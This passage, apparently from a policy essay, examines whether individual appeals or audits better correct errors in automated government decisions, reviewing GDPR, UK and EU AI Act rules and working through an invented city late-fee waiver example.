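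He also warns that appeals can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose software gives 10,000 students an exam grade and gets 1,000 wrong. One hundred students with wrong grades appeal, and reviewers correct 80 of them. But 500 students with correct low grades also appeal, mostly from wealthy families, and reviewers wrongly raise 100 of those. The number of wrong grades is then:

1,000 − 80 + 100 = 1,020

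The appeals have made the grades less accurate and more favourable to the wealthy. If reviewers had wrongly raised only 50 grades, the total would have fallen to 970. So the result depends on who appeals and how good the reviewers are, and Huq has no figures for either in the exam case.

Huq supports his argument with research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, which he reads as showing that people who review even a simple algorithm's results tend to add mistakes. That research compares human judgement with statistical prediction, so it applies well to exam grades but less well to Robodebt, where a payslip could prove the sum wrong. Michigan also fits Huq's argument poorly, because fraud findings involving an investigator held up much better than those made by software alone. Huq replies that the investigators' 44% error rate was still not much better than flipping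 a coin.

His stronger point is that appeals leave undeserved advantages in place. A student whose grade is too high won't complain. An audit can find the mistake in that student's grade as easily as in anyone else's.

### Appeals as a matter of respect

A well-calibrated system can still be wrong about a particular person. If it assigns each of 100 people an 80% chance of having committed fraud, and 80 of them did, it is perfectly calibrated, but 20 innocent people are accused. Huq's right would give those 20 people no grounds for complaint.

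The best defence of individual appeals is that the state owes each person an answer, whether or not appeals make the system more accurate. The state is taking something from a person for a reason that she can understand and dispute. Refusing to hear her because hearings rarely change the result treats her as an object to be sorted.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), in which three prisoners complained that the board had refused them oral hearings. Lord Reed accepted that hearings can improve decisions, but said that they also spare people the sense of injustice they feel when nobody listens. The board could not refuse a hearing merely because the prisoner was unlikely to win release.

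This argument doesn't depend on statistics, so Huq's example can't refute it. But it is strongest when the reviewer's mistakes don't harm anyone else. If a tribunal wrongly pays the cleaner 40 dollars, the treasury can afford it, but if an exam board wrongly raises one student's grade, another may lose a university place. The argument also doesn't support every kind of appeal. A reviewer who has to accept the algorithm's result, as in Australia's aged care system, can listen but can't give the person a real answer.

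Someone who accepts the argument from dignity can still support Huq's audits. Appeals give people a hearing only if they come forward, and audits find the mistakes made about those who don't.

### What the law requires now

European and British law give people several rights against automated decisions, but mostly leave it to them to act.

| Law | Decisions covered | Starting point | What a person can ask for |
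|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | prohibited, with exceptions | human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | allowed with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | the same, plus information about the decision |
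| EU AI Act, Article 86 | based on most kinds of listed high-risk AI, even if a human decides | allowed | an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions to the ban on certain fully automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The second exception is a large one for benefits agencies because governments can write the authorising law themselves, although it must include suitable safeguards.

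European judges have made the rules harder to avoid. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, it ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim before a regulator or court. Australia could handle algorithms it doesn't want to publish the same way.

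Regulators can also act for many people at once. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a human rights group's 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The fine came six years after the complaint, which is a long wait for a driver who can't work, and PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed.

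Britain has gone the other way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law from 5 February 2026, though Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. The regulator, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that an organisation must tell people about the automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British law now depends more on people challenging decisions.

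The details are still unsettled. The regulator's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), was a draft for consultation in March, and the accompanying impact assessment (ICO, 2026) found that organisations were inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. The regulator also has to write a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected by the end of the year. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

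Article 86 of the EU AI Act is wider in one way, because an organisation can't avoid it by having an official sign the decision. But it entitles people only to an explanation, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by humans, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a European Robodebt that averaged people's wages. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Without those rules, the right to an explanation covers few decisions.

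None of these provisions requires an organisation to recheck uncontested decisions, stop collecting money during a dispute or repay everyone after one person wins.

### Testing a late-fee waiver system

Suppose a city charges 50 dollars when someone pays a water bill late. People can ask it to waive the fee, for instance because they were in hospital. The city wants software to decide 200,000 requests a year and expects it to refuse 80,000. (The city and all its figures are invented.)

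The system easily passes the ordinary reversibility test, since each refusal costs a resident 50 dollars and the city can refund it. So the city launches it at full volume. In the first year, 400 people contest a refusal and 240 win, so the city announces that only 0.3% of refusals were wrong. In fact, 12% were wrong. Those 9,600 refusals cost residents 480,000 dollars, and appeals corrected 2.5% of them.

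The amended test would begin with a limit on refusals. The city decides that it can tolerate 100 wrong refusals before its first check, which will take four weeks, and it fears an error rate of up to 25%. The formula limits the software to 100 refusals a week. The software may grant any number of waivers, and officials handle the remaining requests.

After four weeks, checkers redo all 400 refusals without seeing the software's answers. They use the city's bank records, so residents don't have to find receipts. At half an hour each and 40 dollars an hour, this costs 8,000 dollars. They find 48 wrong refusals. In 36 of these, the resident had paid on time, but the due date was a Saturday and the bank didn't pass the money on until Monday.

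The city refunds all 48 residents and changes the software to use the date of payment. It also has to look beyond the waiver system, because 36 of those residents should never have received a late fee, and others with the same problem may have paid it without asking for a waiver. If there were 30,000 of them in the past year, the city would owe them $1.5 million, far more than all the wrong refusals would have cost.

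With the fault repaired, 3% of refusals are still wrong. At full volume, that would be 2,400 errors a year, costing $120,000. The city checks a sample of its officials' past refusals in the same way and finds that 8% were wrong, so the repaired software is more accurate. Having an official spend 15 minutes reviewing every refusal would cost $800,000 a year, far more than the remaining errors. The software can therefore refuse waivers without an official reviewing each case, as long as the city keeps checking a random sample and corrects every similar case when it finds a fault.

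The city should also put the fee on hold until it has answered the request and any appeal. A two-month hold costs the city about 33 cents in interest per person. But if a fee stays unpaid for 90 days, the city's billing system sends the account to a debt collector, who adds 100 dollars, and it may then cut off the water. A refund won't undo a week without water, so an official should contact the household and look at the whole account before either step.
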